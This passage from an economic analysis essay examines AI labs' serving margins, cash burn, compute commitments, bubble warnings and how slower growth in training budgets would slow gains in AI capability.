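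The assumption that revenue would stay the same is doubtful, because competitors can catch up within months and customers do switch. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 24% to 40% in about 18 months, while OpenAI lost its lead and fell to 27%. OpenAI's rebound in the third quarter of 2026 also suggests that revenue depends on new models, since they contributed to it along with the price cuts.

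Stopping training also wouldn't leave investors with much, since OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025 even with no research and development. It would no longer have burned large amounts of cash, but it would have owned an aging model that earned roughly nothing. Its margin has improved since, so the result might be better today, at least until competitors released better models.

OpenAI could also cut training spending partially, by training somewhat smaller models or releasing them less often. But the cuts would have to come early, when the cash burn is largest relative to training spending. Eliminating the burn in the early 2026 forecast would have required cutting the training budget by 78% in 2026 and 88% in 2027. A company that did this probably couldn't keep up with rivals that were still expanding.

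Contracts also limit the choice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. If those commitments are firm, almost nine-tenths of the $856 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute and infrastructure is locked in. They may not be firm, because suppliers that depend on OpenAI have reason to renegotiate before it runs out of money. Microsoft accepted less under a different agreement in April 2026, when it agreed to cap its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue at a total of $38 billion through 2030. Rolfes estimates that the cap will save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion.

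Investors may force OpenAI to show that it can cover its costs before suppliers do. Dina reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, which would cover about half of its expected cash burn in 2027. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, so borrowing is expensive.

OpenAI could also earn more from people it already serves. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI bears the cost of serving them whether or not they see advertisements, so most advertising revenue could go toward training. OpenAI has forecast gross margins of 80% to 85% on its free users, according to The Decoder. Rolfes expects a margin no better than the company's overall 33%, but that seems too low if OpenAI would bear the serving costs anyway. OpenAI's forecast of advertising revenue is more doubtful. The company projects $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, a level that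 took Google about 17 years to reach and Meta about 15.

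## The AI bubble debate and what margins imply for the pace of scaling

People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI shares cost too much, that AI companies lose money serving customers, or that training budgets can't keep growing. Any of these can be true without the others. Investors can overpay for shares in a company that earns a good margin on serving its models, and a company with sensibly priced shares can still run out of money for larger training runs.

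Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 shows how separate these claims are. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That implies a valuation of roughly $1.7 trillion, based on the $2 trillion reported for the day's high in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). PitchBook (2026) had estimated that even a $965 billion valuation requires gross margins of 40% to 50% and 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, which is five to seven times the rate in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic reached only half that revenue, its shareholders could lose a lot of money, but it would still have far more revenue to spend on training than it has now.

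Official warnings are mostly about share prices and debt, so they could be right even if serving models is very profitable. The Bank of England judged in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI shares still looked expensive after a sharp fall, and that the AI boom supports growth but the scale of borrowing makes the financial system more vulnerable. According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, sees a risk if markets overvalue the returns or if profits arrive late, though he also credits AI investment with helping Britain's economy. IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worries that investment, borrowing and profit expectations could outpace productivity.

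Some investors are more optimistic. The broker Needham began covering Anthropic with a "buy" rating and a target of $150 a share, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

### What would survive a crash

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *AI inference is obviously profitable*, argues that serving would continue after a crash because it already makes money. He estimates the cost of running a model with 70 billion parameters on four Nvidia A100 chips, which together produce about 2 million tokens an hour. Power and cooling cost about 13 cents per million tokens, and the chips, at $20,000 each spread over five years, add about 90 cents. The total is roughly $1 per million tokens, while OpenAI charges $4.50 for GPT-5.4-mini, one of its smaller models. That would be a margin of over 75%, but Goedecke concedes that nobody outside the companies knows how large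 their models are.

He also points to open-weight models. Their trained parameters are public, so any firm can run them, and competition should push their price close to the cost of serving. Goedecke cites a price of 87 cents per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong Chinese model. This was a temporary discount from $3.48, so it may not have covered DeepSeek's costs. Even the full price is far below the $12 to $25 that leading companies charged for their flagship models in spring 2026. Some of that difference probably reflects higher serving costs, since the flagship models are likely to be much larger.

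Anthropic's accounts are better evidence. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) traces the 85% margin to the results for January to September 2026, when Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and recorded direct costs of $4.8 billion. One analyst estimated a margin of about 65% after including the cloud providers' cut and the cost of serving free users. OpenAI's margin is lower but also positive, so the claim that serving loses money looks wrong for both companies, at least on average. Flat-rate subscriptions may be an exception. Goedecke thinks they almost certainly lose money, because heavy users of Claude Code would pay about ten times as much at metered prices.

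Goedecke argues that if OpenAI or Anthropic went bankrupt, whoever bought the rights to its models could keep selling access at a profit, because the buyer wouldn't have to pay to train new ones. Existing models would survive, but this wouldn't help fund larger training runs. If several firms acquired the same model, competition would also push its price toward cost, as it does for open-weight models, leaving almost nothing for training.

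A company that stops training while its rivals continue loses its customers to them. If funding ran out for every company, though, no rival would have a better model to offer, so existing models would keep their value and their owners could use the profits to train new ones at a slower pace. This more hopeful argument seems right if everyone stops, but Google could keep training with its advertising profits.

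### Whether prices hold

A company can fund training from serving only if it charges well above cost. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*, a sceptical piece from an investment newsletter, questions the 67% margin in Amodei's stylized example. A richer rival such as Alphabet could force that margin down to perhaps 30%. Prices would have to fall by a little over half, and each dollar spent on serving would then support 43 cents of training instead of $2.

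Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. Nick Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that they can set the price without winning much of the market, because customers can threaten to switch. In October 2026, Meta gave away an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop computers. Microsoft released a small model that selects which larger model should handle each request. Tools like this could let customers use expensive models only for the jobs that need them.

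Anthropic has already felt some of this pressure. Nolan reports that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is only 3% to 4% of the quarter's revenue, but about as large as its operating loss. Lower prices also encourage customers to use more, so Anthropic might not have earned the full $600 million by keeping prices up.

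Nicolas replies that customers will pay extra for the newest model, even though the price of any given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. His evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models:

| OpenRouter, 2026 | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of paid tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Price per million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
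| Price per million tokens, open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price as a multiple of open price | 4.3 | 6.2 |

Closed models accounted for 30% of the tokens sold in October but 72% of the revenue. Nicolas thinks this price premium lasts because Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model about every eight weeks, while open models take around four months to catch up.

I think the shrinking dollar gap between closed and open models matters more than the rising multiple, because companies pay for training in dollars. Closed models cost 93 cents more per million tokens in January and 44 cents more in October. Companies could still earn more in total if serving costs fell as quickly or if customers bought many more tokens. OpenRouter's customers are also developers who compare prices, so large businesses that buy directly may be less sensitive to price.

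If Nicolas is right, a company keeps the premium only by releasing better models every few months, so it can't treat the margin as spare money or cut training for a year without expecting prices to fall.

So far, customers are not leaving. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described companies' "sticker shock" at their AI bills and cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 firms, 40% of which reported cost savings below 10%. But Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

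### Whether outside money lasts

Anthropic has signed contracts on the assumption that this growth will continue. Its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, reached $900.9 billion in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter.

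The first year looks manageable. If Anthropic's other running costs stayed at their third-quarter level, it would need about $102 billion of revenue to cover those costs and the $70.7 billion in payments. That is 50% more than the third-quarter rate, and revenue grew by almost that much in one quarter. Later years are harder because the payments rise to an average of $117 billion.

The total may also differ from what Anthropic ends up paying. An earlier filing gave a slightly smaller total, of which $213.8 billion depends on contract conditions or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Parekh describes a deal with SpaceX, signed in May, that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The earlier filing also excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes'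 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic's customers have promised to spend much less than Anthropic has. Many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, just over 1% of what it has committed to spend. Patience notes that two customers provided about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year. Amodei says Anthropic allows for this by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

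Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised $81.3 billion from its share sale. Together, these equal about half of the payments it has due before the end of 2030. OpenAI is in a much weaker position. It expects to burn $85 billion over 2026 and 2027 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

Anthropic's suppliers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also investors in the company, according to Fortune (2026), so they would probably rather renegotiate than bankrupt it. But in a crash, they would lose a customer and the value of their shares just when Anthropic needed their help. The IMF's Jason Wu has warned that $1.4 trillion of such circular deals could make a market correction worse (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

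Lenders are already distinguishing between borrowers. The largest technology companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Yields on some bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose above 15% in October, but its competitor Lambda still got a $1 billion loan with an investment-grade rating. Patience thinks the difference is whether a creditworthy customer has signed up for the capacity. That customer is often an AI company, so doubts about its margin on serving would make it harder for its suppliers to borrow too.

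Google depends less on any of this. If investors lost patience, it could keep increasing its training budget while OpenAI had to cut back.

### How margins limit the pace

A simple invented example shows how quickly a company can expand training without outside money. A company has $20 billion of revenue and spends $12 billion on training and $6 billion on other costs, not counting serving. The next year it triples its training budget to $36 billion, while other costs stay the same. The funding gap is

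gap = training + other costs − (gross margin × revenue)

| Gross margin | Gap in the first year | Gap if revenue triples to $60 billion | Gap if revenue doubles to $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $12 billion | $24 billion | $30 billion |
| 50% | $8 billion | $12 billion | $22 billion |
| 70% | $4 billion | none | $14 billion |

With a 70% margin, the company can triple its training budget and pay for all of it, but only if revenue also triples. With a 30% margin, the gap between training costs and the profit from serving models doubles, even though revenue has grown as fast as training spending.

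The example favors the companies because it assumes their other costs don't grow. If those costs tripled too, every gap would be three times as large as in the first year, and the company with a 70% margin would need $12 billion from investors. Anthropic falls between these two cases, since its revenue grew about 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026 while its other running costs grew about 2.6-fold.

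Self-funded training can grow faster than revenue for a while if other costs stay fixed. At a 70% margin, the company can fund $8 billion of training itself in the first year and $36 billion in the second, a 4.5-fold increase while revenue triples. If revenue keeps tripling, the amount grows 3.3-fold in the third year and 3.1-fold in the fourth, because the $6 billion of other costs becomes a smaller share of gross profit. A rising margin also helps only temporarily. Going from 50% to 70% raises gross profit by 40%, and from there even eliminating serving costs would add only another 43%.

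This could soon become a limit. The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than that until recently, but the rise from $68 billion in the third quarter to Parekh's $81 billion in late November implies annual growth of only two- to threefold, depending on which month the later figure describes. This is a rough estimate from two data points, and one good product could change the growth rate.

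### What slower training growth would do to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay more capable AI. They measure capability by time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If a company slows its compute growth, its training runs therefore grow more slowly and it discovers fewer algorithmic improvements. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates. They infer that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth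 rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single straight line relating the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training data. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and they don't consider two families decisive.

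Under OpenAI's own compute forecast from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, with halved compute growth slowing progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

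The same rule can convert training budgets into progress. The table assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and that spending on experiments grows as fast as spending on training runs.

| Yearly growth in training budget | Yearly growth in compute | Time for the horizon to double, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.2-fold | same |
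| 2-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.5 times as long |
| 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8 times as long |
| none | 1.5-fold | 4.1 times as long |

If training budgets only doubled each year, progress would slow noticeably but stay fast. It would continue even if budgets stayed flat, because the same money would buy more compute every year.

The dates in the original forecast already look too late. They assume that time horizons double every seven months, but METR, which measures time horizons, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Growth in training compute doesn't seem to have sped up nearly as much, so something else is probably contributing. The forecasting model assumes that compute, not labor, limits research, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing the research themselves. That assumption may not hold for much longer. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it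 "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

Efficiency gains could also loosen the financial limit. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make each unit of training compute go about 3.5 times as far every year, though the uncertainty range is very wide, from roughly 2 to 37 times. Cheaper serving would also raise margins, but only if companies keep the savings, and the rapid fall in prices suggests that customers get much of the benefit.

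Shortages of chips and electricity could also replace money as the main limit on scaling. Nscale, a British data-center company, may have to wait until the 2030s for a grid connection at one of its sites, according to Patience. When capacity is scarce, a company with more money may end up paying more for the same chips, as Anthropic did when it bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter.
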